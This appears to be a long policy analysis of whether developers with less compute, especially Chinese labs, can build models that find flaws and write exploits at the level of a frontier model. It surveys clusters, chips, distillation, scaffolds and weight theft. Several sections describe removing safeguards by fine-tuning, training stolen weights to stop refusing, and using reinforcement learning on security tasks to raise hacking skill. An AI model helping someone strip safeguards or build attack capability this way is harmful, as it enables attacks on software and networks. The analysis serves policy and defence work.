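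The chips also come in many types. ChinaTalk's domestic total includes products from Huawei, Alibaba, Baidu, Cambricon, Hygon and at least five other designers. *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (Cunningham, 2026) explains that a developer can't simply wire them together, because they use different software, number formats and ways of communicating. A mixed collection can still run experiments, fine-tune models and handle user requests, which frees a uniform cluster for the main training run.

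A training run needs that cluster because a large model doesn't fit on one chip. The developer splits it across many chips, which have to exchange intermediate results at every layer of the model before continuing. The developer also trains several copies of the model at once, and these have to combine their corrections after each batch of data, so one slow or broken machine can hold up thousands of others.

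Nvidia connects 72 chips in a rack, and each can send 900 gigabytes per second to the others. Outside the rack, the speed drops to 100 gigabytes per second, so developers arrange the work to keep the heaviest traffic inside.

The largest uniform clusters in China are small by American standards. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, used satellite images to measure the cooling equipment at each building of Huawei's flagship site in Inner Mongolia. From this they worked out how much power the site could support, and they used Huawei's sales at the time to estimate which chips were inside. They estimated that about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs were in operation. Together these chips have the computing power of about 81,000 H100s (90% range 36,000 to 141,000), or 7% of the computing power of Colossus 2.

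After a broad search, Cottier and Bye found only two other Chinese sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. One is Huawei's campus at Wuhu. The other is at Ulanqab, and its user may be ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. According to Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab*, the site has Ascend 910Cs equivalent to about 123,000 H100s. Epoch expects it to reach 388,000 H100-equivalents by the third quarter of 2027, while Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects 141,000 for Horinger in early 2028. A site at Zhangbei owned by Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud company, draws nearly the same amount of power as Horinger, but Epoch AI's *Alibaba Zhangbei* puts it at 32,000 because it uses H20s.

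### Rented clusters abroad

Chinese companies may have better clusters outside China. ByteDance is working with Aolani Cloud to install about 36,000 Nvidia B200 chips in Malaysia, at a cost of more than $2.5 billion, according to The Online Citizen's *ByteDance deploying 36,000 Nvidia B200 chips in Malaysia* (2026), which cites the Wall Street Journal. A B200 counts as about 2.5 H100s, so these chips would equal about 90,000 H100s.

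The delay in sending data over long distances doesn't seem to prevent Chinese developers from using rented capacity for large training runs. The heavy traffic in a training run is between chips in the same building, and an engineer in Beijing only has to send code and read the results. ChinaTalk cites the delay as a reason to doubt that they can use rented capacity this way, but a reader disagreed in a comment under the article and thought that Chinese restrictions on sending user data abroad were probably a bigger obstacle.

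Epoch AI's *DayOne Nusajaya* describes a site in Johor, Malaysia, with Nvidia chips equivalent to an estimated 584,000 H100s, nearly five times the computing power of any known site in China. Epoch doesn't know who owns the chips, which could complete the 1.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP run in about a month.

### What weaker chips cost

Huang argued that a country with enough electricity can make up for weaker chips by using more of them. Huawei has shown that this works to some extent. Its CloudMatrix system links 384 Ascend 910C chips and, according to SemiAnalysis' *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*, can do almost twice as many operations per second as Nvidia's 72-chip rack. Each Huawei chip is a third as fast as Nvidia's, but the system has five times as many.

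The advantage shrinks in a long training run. Cunningham estimates that one Nvidia GB300 does the work of three to five Ascends when serving users, but eight to ten when training. Since a GB300 counts as about 2.5 H100s, an Ascend does only 0.25 to 0.3 times the training work of an H100, even though the 910C counts as 0.76 on paper. By this measure, Horinger is equivalent to about 30,000 H100s for training and would need about 20 months to complete the 1.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP run.

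The loss has several causes. The 910C can't train in the 8-bit format that DeepSeek uses. Larger systems also need more switches and optical links, which fail more often. Huawei's next system, due in late 2026, connects 8,192 chips, but messages between distant chips have to pass through shared parts of the network, where congestion can delay them.

Huawei's software is also much less mature than Nvidia's. Leading labs have used CUDA, Nvidia's tools for programming its chips, for many years, while Huawei's equivalent, CANN, has had far less use. Epoch AI reports that DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips but couldn't complete a run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia. CANN could improve quickly, because Chinese labs that have no better chips have a strong reason to find its faults and help Huawei fix them.

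### Electricity and memory

Huang was right about the energy. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (2026), a Rhodium Group study by Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, also rates China ahead in energy, but finds the G7 countries and their partners dominant in chips and cloud infrastructure. In August a Chinese company opened an AI campus in Ulanqab with a planned capacity of 2 gigawatts, according to *Envision, DeepSeek's Ulanqab pivot taps China's energy strengths, natl plan* (2026), an article in the Chinese state media outlet Global Times. At Horinger's ratio of computing power to electricity, all the chips Huawei will make in 2026 would need about 1.9 gigawatts, which is within the Ulanqab campus's planned capacity.

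So China could power many more chips than it has. But its empty data centres are less useful than Huang suggested, because AI servers need far more power and cooling per rack than ordinary ones. One of the three zones at Horinger has buildings much like those in the other two, but so few cooling towers that Cottier and Bye think it is unlikely to house powerful AI chips.

A shortage of memory limits how many AI chips Huawei can make. An AI chip consists of logic dies, which do the arithmetic, and usually stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which supply them with data. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* estimates that Chinese factories could make tens of millions of logic dies a year for Huawei's Ascend chips if they used all their advanced capacity for this. But Chinese companies are only beginning to make HBM in quantity. Huawei has been relying on smuggled HBM and on a stockpile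 of more than 10 million foreign stacks, which Chinese firms built up before American controls on HBM took effect in December 2024. In a study of Huawei's plans up to 2031, Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026.

The shortage affects which chips Huawei makes. Of the 1.5 million Ascends that Epoch expects in 2026, half are 950PRs, which use slower, more plentiful memory and are meant for processing users' prompts. Another 430,000 are 910Cs with stockpiled or smuggled HBM. Only 240,000 have Chinese HBM, and the remaining 80,000 have smuggled HBM. All the Ascends together have less than 4% of the computing power that Epoch expects from Nvidia's chips that year, which is equivalent to 23 million H100s.

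The gap is much wider if we count only Chinese-made HBM for Huawei. In 2026, Nvidia has 73 times as much usable memory as Huawei and gets 2.7 times as much computing power out of each gigabyte, so it can produce nearly 200 times as much computing power in total. Epoch expects the memory gap to fall to 11 times by 2028, as Chinese factories expand. But by then Nvidia's improved chips will get nine times as much computing power out of each gigabyte as Huawei's, so the overall gap will only halve, to about 100 times. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much HBM as its Chinese suppliers could give it in 2028, which Epoch considers implausible, it would produce about 11% as much computing power as Nvidia.

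This weakens Huang's other argument, that Huawei would replace every chip Nvidia doesn't sell. If memory already limits how many chips Huawei can make, Huawei can't make more in the next few years just because Nvidia stops competing with it.

### What have Chinese labs trained on Chinese chips?

The food-delivery company Meituan has the strongest claim. It says it trained LongCat 2.0, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, on more than 50,000 Chinese accelerators. Cunningham checked whether this account is consistent. LongCat uses about 48 billion parameters for each token, and Meituan reports more than 35 trillion tokens of training data, so by the rule of six the run took about 10²⁵ FLOP. Meituan also says its chips had less memory than Nvidia's H800, which rules out Huawei's newer models and suggests they were Ascend 910Bs or something similar. If those chips reached 30% of their peak speed,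 as Huawei has reported for a run on about 6,000 Ascends, 50,000 of them would need about 33 days, including time for failures and restarts.

Cunningham concludes that the claim is feasible and consistent. Meituan says it never had to go back to an earlier saved copy of the model, which would be impressive on so many chips, but nobody outside the company can check this. The run used less than a hundredth of the compute in the Mythos estimate, and the model performs about as well as smaller, cheaper Western ones such as Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite.

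DeepSeek has been more cautious. According to a leaked transcript of a July 2026 question session with investors, it had an allocation of about 16,000 Huawei chips, which its founder, Liang Wenfeng, called equivalent to about 4,000 of Nvidia's recent ones. Cunningham finds that ratio reasonable for serving users, but not for training. A fleet of that size could plausibly handle DeepSeek's current traffic and much of its reinforcement learning, which consists mostly of running the model. The transcript doesn't show that DeepSeek pre-trained its V4 model on Huawei chips, and the company still seems to reserve Nvidia hardware for its most important runs.

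DeepSeek wants at least 160,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DT chips for a new data centre in Inner Mongolia, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026), which cites Bloomberg. That is half the 950DTs that Epoch expects Huawei to make in 2026. DeepSeek intends to use the chips to run its models for users and currently has no plans to train on them.

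Larger runs on Chinese chips look possible. Training Moonshot's Kimi K3 may have taken about 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, if Moonshot used as much data as Meituan did. Cunningham estimates that 50,000 Ascend 950DTs could do a run of that size in 49 days, or 33 to 146 days depending on how well the cluster worked. The same number of GB300s would need about five days. A lab using the Ascends would also have to run experiments first, so it would need priority on a large cluster for many months.

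### Could several sites train one model?

The swaps at every layer have to stay within a cluster, but the sites only need to combine their corrections once per batch, which they can do over long distances. For a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, like Kimi K3, each exchange involves about 5.6 terabytes if every correction takes two bytes. This would take seven and a half minutes over a link that carries 100 gigabits per second, which is far too slow if a batch takes well under a minute. At 10 terabits per second it would take less than five seconds. Whether distance is an obstacle therefore depends mostly on how much fibre the developer can get. Google trained Gemini Ultra across several data centres in 2023. Developers can also combine the corrections less often, though this may make the model worse.

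China has been building networks that link data centres so they can work together. Introl's *China's 1,243-Mile AI Supercomputer*, a post on a vendor's blog, describes a test network that connects 40 cities and supposedly reaches 98% of the efficiency of a single data centre. Testing whether this holds for frontier models would require a large training run.

If training across several sites works, and Wuhu is about the size of Horinger, the three largest known Chinese sites together have about 380,000 Ascends, equivalent to a little over 100,000 H100s for training. They could finish the 1.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP run in under six months. Multi-site training could therefore make a real difference to what China can do, but it doesn't add any chips, and the owners would have to stop using all three sites for anything else.

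### Everybody else

Outside the United States and China, the big data centres mostly serve American companies. Epoch AI's list of the largest sites names only one user that is neither American nor Chinese, G42 of the United Arab Emirates. G42 also owns a site in the Emirates that should reach 250,000 H100-equivalents around the end of 2026, but Epoch lists OpenAI as the user of that site.

Start-ups and universities have to rent chips. At the $2 per chip-hour used earlier, $10 million pays for about 2,300 H100s for 90 days. On the same optimistic assumptions as the Mythos estimate, those chips would provide about 1.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, slightly more than was used to pre-train DeepSeek V4 Pro. Well-funded start-ups and a few universities could afford this, though they would also have to pay for the experiments beforehand and find people who know how to run such a cluster.

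There don't seem to be any public estimates of the compute that criminal groups control. A rich ransomware gang might have $10 million, but to train its own model it would have to rent thousands of chips for months without attracting attention, and hire a research team. It would be much easier to use a model someone else had trained.

### Who could do a run of 10²⁷ FLOP?

Any of the five American labs could get that much compute. At the end of 2025, 200,000 H100-equivalents were about 11% of OpenAI's total compute, or 22% of its research compute, and nearly a third of xAI's total. OpenAI and Anthropic have been roughly quadrupling their compute each year, so such a run would probably now use only 3 to 5% of either company's compute.

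Comparable company-wide figures don't exist for Chinese developers, but the same calculation is possible for known sites and allocations. The times below are based on counting each Ascend as 0.28 of an H100. They may be too short, because Cunningham's own timings for Huawei chips are nearly twice as long.

| Developer | Known compute | H100-equivalents on paper | Time for 1.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
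| ByteDance | 36,000 B200s in Malaysia (planned) | 90,000 | 7 months |
| ByteDance (possibly) | Ulanqab site | 123,000 | 13 months |
| Alibaba | Zhangbei site | 32,000 | 18 months |
| Huawei | Horinger site | 81,000 | 19 months |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | what its research budget could rent | 12,000 | 4 years |
| DeepSeek | 16,000 Ascends, without its Nvidia chips | 8,000 | 11 years |

(The figure for Z.ai assumes that it spent its $216 million of research compute from mid-2024 to mid-2025 at $2 per chip-hour.)

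If training runs longer than about nine months make no sense, ByteDance is the only Chinese company here that could plausibly complete a run this large on a single set of chips, and it would have to use those chips for nothing else for most of that time. The chips would also need to be in one cluster or in well-connected clusters, and the reports don't establish that they are. Alibaba and Huawei have other sites and might reach the same amount of compute by combining several.

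Smaller labs may have more trouble finding the chips than the money. Moonshot raised $3.5 billion in its latest funding round, about four times the estimated rental cost of the final run. But the run would need chips equivalent to 200,000 H100s in one place for three months, and no known site in China has that many. A lab like Moonshot would have to rent them abroad.

Huang's claim that such compute is "abundantly available in China" is true of the country's total, but nearly all of its developers have too little for a 10²⁷ FLOP run. That changes quickly if a follower needs less compute. A run of 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP would take about two months at Horinger and three weeks on ByteDance's Malaysian chips.

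## Can data, training methods or other developers' models replace compute?

A developer that can't afford a 10²⁷ FLOP training run might still get a dangerous model another way. How easy this is depends largely on where Mythos's hacking skill came from. If much of it came from specialised training, a smaller developer could train a model for hacking directly and skip much of the general training.

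### Where did the hacking skill come from?

Anthropic attributes Mythos Preview's skill at writing exploits to general improvement, and Carlini and colleagues add that the same gains also made the model better at repairing flaws. The improvement in exploit writing was abrupt. In one experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 tried several hundred times to turn flaws it had found in Firefox's JavaScript engine into working exploits and succeeded twice, while Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times. The target lacked the real browser's sandbox and some of its other defences. Cheng and colleagues write that Anthropic was more worried by the model's skill at developing exploits and combining them into complete attacks than by its skill at finding flaws.

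Anthropic has said it didn't explicitly train the model for hacking, but the model may still have had a good deal of relevant training. Any large collection of code contains security patches and discussions of flaws, and learning to debug programs is close to learning to find vulnerabilities. *Claude Mythos Preview*, an outside summary of the model's system card (the document in which a developer describes a model and its tests), describes training on public internet data, other datasets and synthetic data, followed by substantial further training. This description is too general to show how much of the material was about security.

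Moonshot's Kimi K3 does well on general tests but poorly at writing exploits. Unless the general tests overstate its ability, this is a reason to doubt that general ability is enough for writing exploits well. A reasonable guess is that a model needs strong general ability to reach Mythos's level, but also something else that Anthropic's training supplied, intentionally or not.

### Training on security tasks

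Specialised reinforcement learning is the most direct way to improve hacking skills without relying on compute alone. It needs tasks that a computer can score without human help, and security has many. For example, when a program mishandles its memory, a checking tool can detect the error and stop the program. Carlini and colleagues say such tools separate real flaws from imaginary ones perfectly, and that all 112 flaws Opus 4.6 reported to Firefox were real.

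Ready-made tasks also exist, such as those in CyberGym, a benchmark with more than a thousand known flaws in real software. The model gets a program's source code and a description of the flaw, and has to produce an input that crashes the faulty version but not the repaired one. Researchers built CyberGym for testing, but a developer could use the same set-up for training.

The compute for this is within reach of a lab that can already train a large model. Suppose a model the size of DeepSeek V4 Pro, with 49 billion active parameters, makes a million attempts of 10 million tokens each. Generating the attempts takes two operations per active parameter and token, and training on all of them takes another six:

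8 × (49 × 10⁹) × (10⁷ × 10⁶) ≈ 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

That is less than half the compute DeepSeek used to pre-train the model, and about 1/300 of the forum estimate for Mythos. Because reinforcement learning uses chips inefficiently, it would still take roughly one to three times as many chip-hours as the pre-training did. A lab like DeepSeek could therefore plausibly pay for it, but a small start-up couldn't.

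The harder problem is getting started, because reinforcement learning makes successful behaviour more common, and a model that never succeeds has nothing to learn from. K3 didn't achieve arbitrary code execution on any of ExploitBench's 41 flaws. A developer can partly get around this by rewarding intermediate steps, such as reading memory that should be out of reach, or by starting with easier targets. There doesn't seem to be a public experiment that shows whether this is enough to get a mid-sized model to Mythos's level. *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks* (García-Carrasco, Sanchis and colleagues, 2026) describes the nearest result, a much smaller one, in its review of earlier work. Another team specialised a 7-billion-parameter model for attacks on simulated networks, and it performed about as well as much larger commercial models. But it ran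 on a single graphics card and had learned one role in a simplified setting.

### Could China's cyber ranges supply the data?

China may have training material that others lack. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, a think-tank analysis, warns that the cyber ranges on which Chinese hackers practise could produce data for automating attacks. The Record's *Leaked technical documents show China rehearsing cyberattacks on neighbors’ critical infrastructure* describes the leak behind this concern. The files came from the malware-infected computer of a developer who worked on the Expedition Cloud platform, and outside experts were highly confident that the files were authentic.

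Expedition Cloud lets attackers practise on replicas of foreign power and transport networks. A reconnaissance group maps the network, then an attack group breaks in, with no role for defenders. The platform records the traffic, system activity and operators' decisions so analysts can replay an exercise and compare methods. Dakota Cary, a China specialist at the security company SentinelOne, thinks the end goal is to automate attacks on networks. Allar Vallaots, who helps run an Estonian cyber range that NATO uses, compares the possible result to a chess computer that tries different scenarios until it finds the best attack.

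An AI developer could use a range like this to train a model to imitate the recordings, or let it practise in the replicas as many times as compute allows. Practice is probably more valuable, because human teams can only produce so many recordings. But the leak doesn't show that anyone has trained a model in either way. The platform also expects customers to bring their own hacking tools, so it would mainly teach a model to find its way through a network. It would help less with writing exploits, where Mythos's advance was largest. The chess comparison is also imperfect, as The Record itself points out, because unlike real networks, chess has fixed rules.

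### Scaffolds and the small-model replications

A scaffold improves results without changing the model. Anthropic used a simple one. Carlini and colleagues put a program and its source code in an isolated container, asked Mythos Preview to rank the files by how likely they were to contain flaws, and started a separate copy of the model on each promising file. Each copy read the code, ran the program to test for suspected flaws, and wrote a report. Another copy judged whether the report was real and interesting.

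In April 2026 the security company AISLE, which sells this kind of system, argued that the system matters more than the model inside it. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, AISLE's founder, Fort, gave the faulty code behind two of Anthropic's showcase discoveries to small, cheap models, most of which anyone can download. One flaw, in the operating system FreeBSD, was a fairly simple buffer overflow, in which a program writes more data into a space than the space can hold. The other was the 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, which takes some careful reasoning about how computers compare numbers. After a reader objected, Fort also tested whether the models recognised the repaired FreeBSD code as safe. The table shows the models that took all three tests.

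| Model | FreeBSD flaw found | Repaired code recognised as safe | Grade on OpenBSD flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120b | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | A+ |
| Qwen3 32B | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | F |
| Codestral 2508 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 | D |
| Kimi K2 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | A− |
| DeepSeek R1 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | B− |
| GPT-OSS-20b | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | C |

GPT-OSS-120b's result is impressive because the model uses only 5.1 billion parameters per token. But the perfect scores in the first column mean much less when read with the second, because three of the six models reported a flaw every time, whether or not there was one.

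The main objection is that Fort had already done the hardest part by giving the models the right function, in some cases with a hint about what to look for. He acknowledges this and calls the results an upper bound on what the models would do in a fully autonomous search. Performance drops quickly when models have to search more code. In *Needles and haystacks*, Semgrep, another security vendor, gave five models the whole OpenBSD file and asked them to find the vulnerability. None gave a completely correct answer in eight attempts each. Alibaba's Qwen 3.6-plus came closest, mentioning the right function every time but making it the main finding only once. The other four included Opus 4.6 and the leading OpenAI and Google models of the time, so the task was hard for expensive models too.

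Fort replies that a good scaffold can isolate the code by itself, and that cheap models make it affordable to check everything. This works only if the scaffold can filter out the false alarms. In a program with 10,000 functions, one of them faulty, a model that wrongly flags a tenth of the safe ones produces about 1,000 false alarms. Fort's models wrongly flagged the repaired function more often than that, though ordinary safe code is presumably easier to judge than recently repaired code. A scaffold can discard false alarms automatically by requiring an input that makes the program fail, but then the model has to be able to produce one.

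García-Carrasco and colleagues found that small models often fail at turning a correct explanation of a flaw into an input that triggers it. They tested twelve configurations of Alibaba's Qwen models, from 4 to 35 billion parameters, on ten CyberGym tasks, with three runs per task, all on one graphics card. In nearly every run they examined, including failed ones, the model named the faulty function and explained the flaw correctly, which is less surprising given that it started with a description. Even the smallest model solved most of the six easier tasks, but the harder ones needed a model with 27 billion parameters. The best configurations succeeded in 21 of 30 runs.

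That is a lot for a single card, since none of the eight open models in an early study exploited any of the real flaws they were tested on. But a crash is only the second of ExploitBench's five tiers, far short of taking control. The flaws were also public, so the models may have seen some of them in training.

The best evidence for scaffolds comes from *Code-Augur* (Luo, Zafar and colleagues, 2026), which describes a system that starts with a whole codebase. When an AI code reviewer decides that a piece of code is safe, nobody checks its judgement. The scaffold addresses this by making the model write the assumption behind each such judgement into the program as a check. A fuzzer, an ordinary program that generates huge numbers of test inputs, then tries to break the assumption. If it succeeds, either the code has a real flaw or the model has misunderstood the code and needs to look again.

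In one example, a graphics library was supposed to make sure that two descriptions of the same pixel had the same number of colour channels. A special case skipped the comparison, but a model reading the code would conclude that the numbers always matched. A fuzzer on its own would be unlikely to reach the resulting crash, which happens much later in the program. It has a better chance of breaking the written assumption that the numbers match, because that happens earlier.

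On two benchmarks, Code-Augur found 34% to 370% more flaws than Claude Code and Atlantis, which won a US government competition. It also found 22 new flaws in widely used open-source software, and developers have confirmed or fixed 16 of them. With DeepSeek V4 Pro as its model, finding a flaw in the encryption library wolfSSL that Mythos had been the first to report cost $1.39. Prices like this can mislead if they leave out unsuccessful searches. For example, the run in which Mythos Preview found the OpenBSD flaw cost less than $50, but it was one of a thousand runs that together cost nearly $20,000 and produced several dozen other findings.

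AISLE also points to the real flaws it has found, which it says anyone can check in public security advisories. Fort counts more than 180 confirmed flaws, including 15 in the encryption library OpenSSL. He writes that AISLE used a range of models and got its best results with ones that weren't Anthropic's. This shows that finding serious flaws doesn't require Mythos, but it may still take a large model, because those other models may have been large ones from OpenAI or Google.

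So scaffolds replace a good deal of compute in finding flaws, but the evidence is much weaker for writing exploits. Fort asked his models how they would fit a large attack into the small space that the FreeBSD flaw allows. None produced Mythos's solution, and although several suggested plausible alternatives, he didn't test them. He agrees that Mythos probably differs from other models in its ability to write exploits. In the Firefox experiment, the choice of model made about a ninetyfold difference. Scaffolds can still help with attacks on whole networks. IAPS notes that smaller models from as early as late 2024 completed some cyber ranges once researchers gave them suitable tools and coordination. But anyone with a stronger model can use the same scaffolds, and Luo and colleagues' method would presumably also improve Mythos.

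### Fine-tuning an open-weight model

Someone who downloads an open-weight model gets the result of its training compute for free and can then fine-tune it, which means training it a little further on their own data. DeepSeek V4 Pro was trained on about 32 trillion tokens. Fine-tuning it on a billion tokens of security material would take 1/32,000 of that compute, or about 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP. At the earlier price of $2 per chip-hour and 30% of an H100's 16-bit speed, the chip time would cost less than $1,000. Criminal groups that could never train such a model could easily afford this, although they would need enough chips to hold the whole model at once.

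Fine-tuning can also remove a model's safeguards. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, says this of open-weight models in general. An attacker may not need to fine-tune K3 for this purpose. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that British and American government testers found its safeguards didn't stop it from developing exploits or carrying out attacks.

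How much skill fine-tuning adds is less clear. A small amount of new material can teach a model a format, a set of tools or a narrow job, as with the 7-billion-parameter model above. But that material is unlikely to turn a model that can't write a browser exploit into one that can, because writing one takes long chains of reasoning that the model must already be able to do. Large gains would have to come from reinforcement learning at the scale of the earlier calculation, which takes a nontrivial amount of compute.

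Fine-tuning therefore depends on what the best-equipped open developers decide to publish. Anthropic claims that Chinese labs are starting to withhold their best models. If that continues, the gap between the leading models and those anyone can download will grow, regardless of what fine-tuning costs.

### Distillation

Distillation gives a developer some of the benefit of a model it can't download. The developer sends a stronger model many tasks, collects the answers, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. This saves the developer the work and expense of making good examples of how to solve hard problems. Labs routinely distill their own models, but Anthropic and OpenAI object when their models are distilled by competitors.

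Anthropic has made the most specific accusations. Freifeld (2026), in *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*, a Reuters report, gives these numbers of exchanges with Claude:

- Alibaba: more than 28.8 million, through almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts, between 22 April and 5 June 2026
- MiniMax: more than 13 million
- Moonshot: more than 3.4 million
- DeepSeek: more than 150,000

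The figure for Alibaba comes from a letter to two senators in June, and the others come from a post Anthropic published in February. Alibaba did not immediately respond to Reuters. According to ICTbusiness' *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Gaining Illicit Access to Claude*, the letter said the operators were targeting Claude's skills in software engineering, agentic reasoning and long tasks. If hacking skill grows out of general coding ability, a developer seeking it would want to copy these skills first.

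In July, Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, said that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable model to build Kimi K3 and had used banned Nvidia chips in Thailand (The Next Web, *White House accuses Moonshot of distilling Anthropic’s Fable to build Kimi K3*). Moonshot didn't answer CyberScoop's request for comment, but one of its employees, Randy Xia, disputed the distillation claim on social media. Xia wrote that Fable had come out on 1 July and K3 on 15 July, so Moonshot would have had to research, distil, train and release a frontier model in 15 days, which Xia said belonged in the Guinness records (Wallstreetcn, *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼*).

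This reply is weaker than it sounds. Freifeld reports that on 12 June the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's latest Mythos and Fable models, and that Anthropic then disabled access to them worldwide, so Fable must have been available before that. Distillation also doesn't require starting from scratch, so Moonshot could have pre-trained K3 long before and used Fable's answers only in the last stage. None of this shows that Moonshot did so, and Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, reports that researchers pointed to the lack of evidence and that some drew attention to K3's technical innovations. In *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, China's Ministry of Commerce rejects the accusation and adds that distillation is common in both countries.

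The 28.8 million exchanges with Alibaba's alleged accounts would total 288 billion tokens even if each produced 10,000, which is a generous assumption. That is less than 1% of the data used to pre-train DeepSeek V4 Pro. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would come to 1.5 billion tokens at most. Distillation on this scale can't replace pre-training, but it can replace some of the work before and after it, such as producing good examples and finding out by experiment which ones help. Consistent with this, Anthropic cites a former ByteDance researcher who says Chinese labs use distillation to avoid investing in their own data pipelines. Since experiments and data take up most of a leading lab's research compute, distillation could save a lot of compute even though the final training run needs just as much.

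Anthropic argues that a lab needs a minimum amount of compute to distil effectively, and that better algorithms multiply the effect of compute but can't replace it. The company wants tighter chip controls, so one would expect it to argue this, but the arithmetic supports at least the first claim. Chip controls don't directly restrict distillation, as Osmonbekov (2026) notes in Fortune.

### Does distillation explain Kimi K3?

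The Decoder suggests that distillation could explain why K3 is so much better at general tasks than at exploits. Anthropic's public models refuse or block advanced hacking requests. Anthropic (2026) describes Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in their system card as two versions of the same model, with extra safeguards on Fable against high-risk work in cybersecurity and biology. A lab that collected Fable's answers would get many examples of good programming but very few of exploit writing. The government testers, however, switched off the American models' safeguards, so they measured skills that outsiders could hardly have copied.

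The explanation fits two other facts. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview to selected organisations, so the fraudulent accounts in the Alibaba case almost certainly used weaker models. K3 also came relatively closer to the American models in the simulated network attack than on exploits, and moving through a network is more like an AI agent's ordinary work than writing exploits is.

But a lab that had never distilled anything could end up with the same profile. It might have trained its model very little on exploits, or optimised it for the general tests that customers look at. Or exploit writing may need more compute than most skills, because one mistake in a long chain of steps ruins the attempt. K3's scores aren't enough to tell which explanation is right. If The Decoder is right, though, safeguards on public models limit which skills a competitor can copy, as well as stopping individual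 users from misusing the models.

### Stealing the weights

A thief who copied the weights of a model like Mythos would have all of its skills without needing the compute used to train it. The weights of a model with a trillion parameters take up about a terabyte at 8 bits per parameter, which fits on a cheap portable drive. Safeguards that run as separate software on the developer's servers wouldn't come with the weights, and the thief could train the model to stop refusing requests. The thief could also have the model write as many exploits as their chips can generate, and use these to train other models. That would remove the obstacle that, according to The Decoder, held K3 back.

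In 2023, someone leaked the weights of Meta's first Llama model online about a week after Meta began sharing them with approved researchers. But Meta had already sent those weights to many outsiders, whereas a user of Claude normally receives only its answers. The accusations against Alibaba, Moonshot and the others concern answers, not weights. Anthropic's policy paper lists two workarounds that keep Chinese labs close to American ones: evading the chip controls and gaining illicit access to American models' outputs. If Anthropic believed that the labs had also stolen weights, it would probably have said so, although a company might not want to publicize that.

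The probability of a successful model theft is very hard to estimate from public information, but its effect is easier to predict. The thief would match the leading developer immediately, then slowly fall behind, because improving the stolen model would still require compute.

### Is the focus on compute a mirage?

In *The LLM Mirage*, Berkeley researchers Gupta and Reddie (2026) argue that American officials have mistakenly come to treat the compute used to train a model as a measure of how dangerous it is, mainly because chips and FLOPs are easy to count. They say rules based on this measure cover the most expensive models but leave cheaper routes to weapons open. They don't claim that compute is irrelevant, but they want governments to define AI weapons by their effects, test directly what systems can do, and adjust hardware limits based on the results.

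Developers can use less compute by training models more efficiently or by specialising them for narrow tasks. Chinese companies trained strong models such as DeepSeek-R1 on chips that complied with the export rules. Ukraine's military uses specialised models with only millions of parameters, on hardware about one-fourteenth as powerful as an Nvidia H200. A Chinese dataset called Zhousidun is designed for training models to identify radars and missile components on American and allied destroyers.

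These examples show that some dangerous AI needs little compute, but recognising ships is very different from hacking. A ship-recognition model has only one task, the categories are fixed in advance, and people can label the pictures. An attacker's model has to read unfamiliar software, work out what might be wrong with it, and revise that idea when an attempt fails. So far, large general models do this best. Gupta and Reddie list vulnerability discovery and exploit writing among the capabilities that governments should test, but they don't show that a small specialised model can do either at Mythos's level.

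The evidence on hacking supports them in part. Finding flaws is much less exclusive than Anthropic's announcement suggested, and an open model with a good scaffold can achieve a lot. The case against a fixed compute threshold is stronger still. In 2023 President Biden's executive order on AI singled out models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Kimi K3 may have taken only about a quarter of that, which would put it below the threshold, yet the government testers concluded that it can attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once someone has given it access.

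A training run of K3's estimated size would still cost about $17 million at the prices and efficiency assumed for Mythos, not counting experiments, and it needs a large cluster. Gupta and Reddie's cheapest examples, by contrast, run on hardware that no export rule could realistically keep from a determined buyer. For hacking, the closest equivalent is an officially released, compressed version of a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model. Its weights take up 14 gigabytes, small enough for many gaming cards. In García-Carrasco and colleagues' tests, it reproduced known crashes about as often as the full version, but an attacker would need several more steps to turn a crash into a break-in.

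## How far behind in hacking skill are developers with less compute?

The leading Chinese labs train with far less compute than Anthropic or OpenAI, and they publish the weights of many of their models, so outsiders can test how well those models hack. Britain's AISI and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the US Commerce Department have done much of the careful public testing. For each Chinese model, they look for an earlier American model that does about as well and count the months between the two releases. This capability lag has mostly been between four and seven months for the best Chinese models of 2026.

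### The lag in mid-2026

In July, UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reported results for Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. One part of the testing used 70 narrow tasks, such as working out what a program does without its source code, attacking a website or breaking a cipher. Each model had five attempts per task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. Most of the tasks are not very hard, since 43 are meant for people with at most three years' security experience and only 8 for people with ten years or more. The other part used cyber ranges, including "The Last Ones".

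| Chinese model | Test | Comparable American model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Narrow tasks | Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
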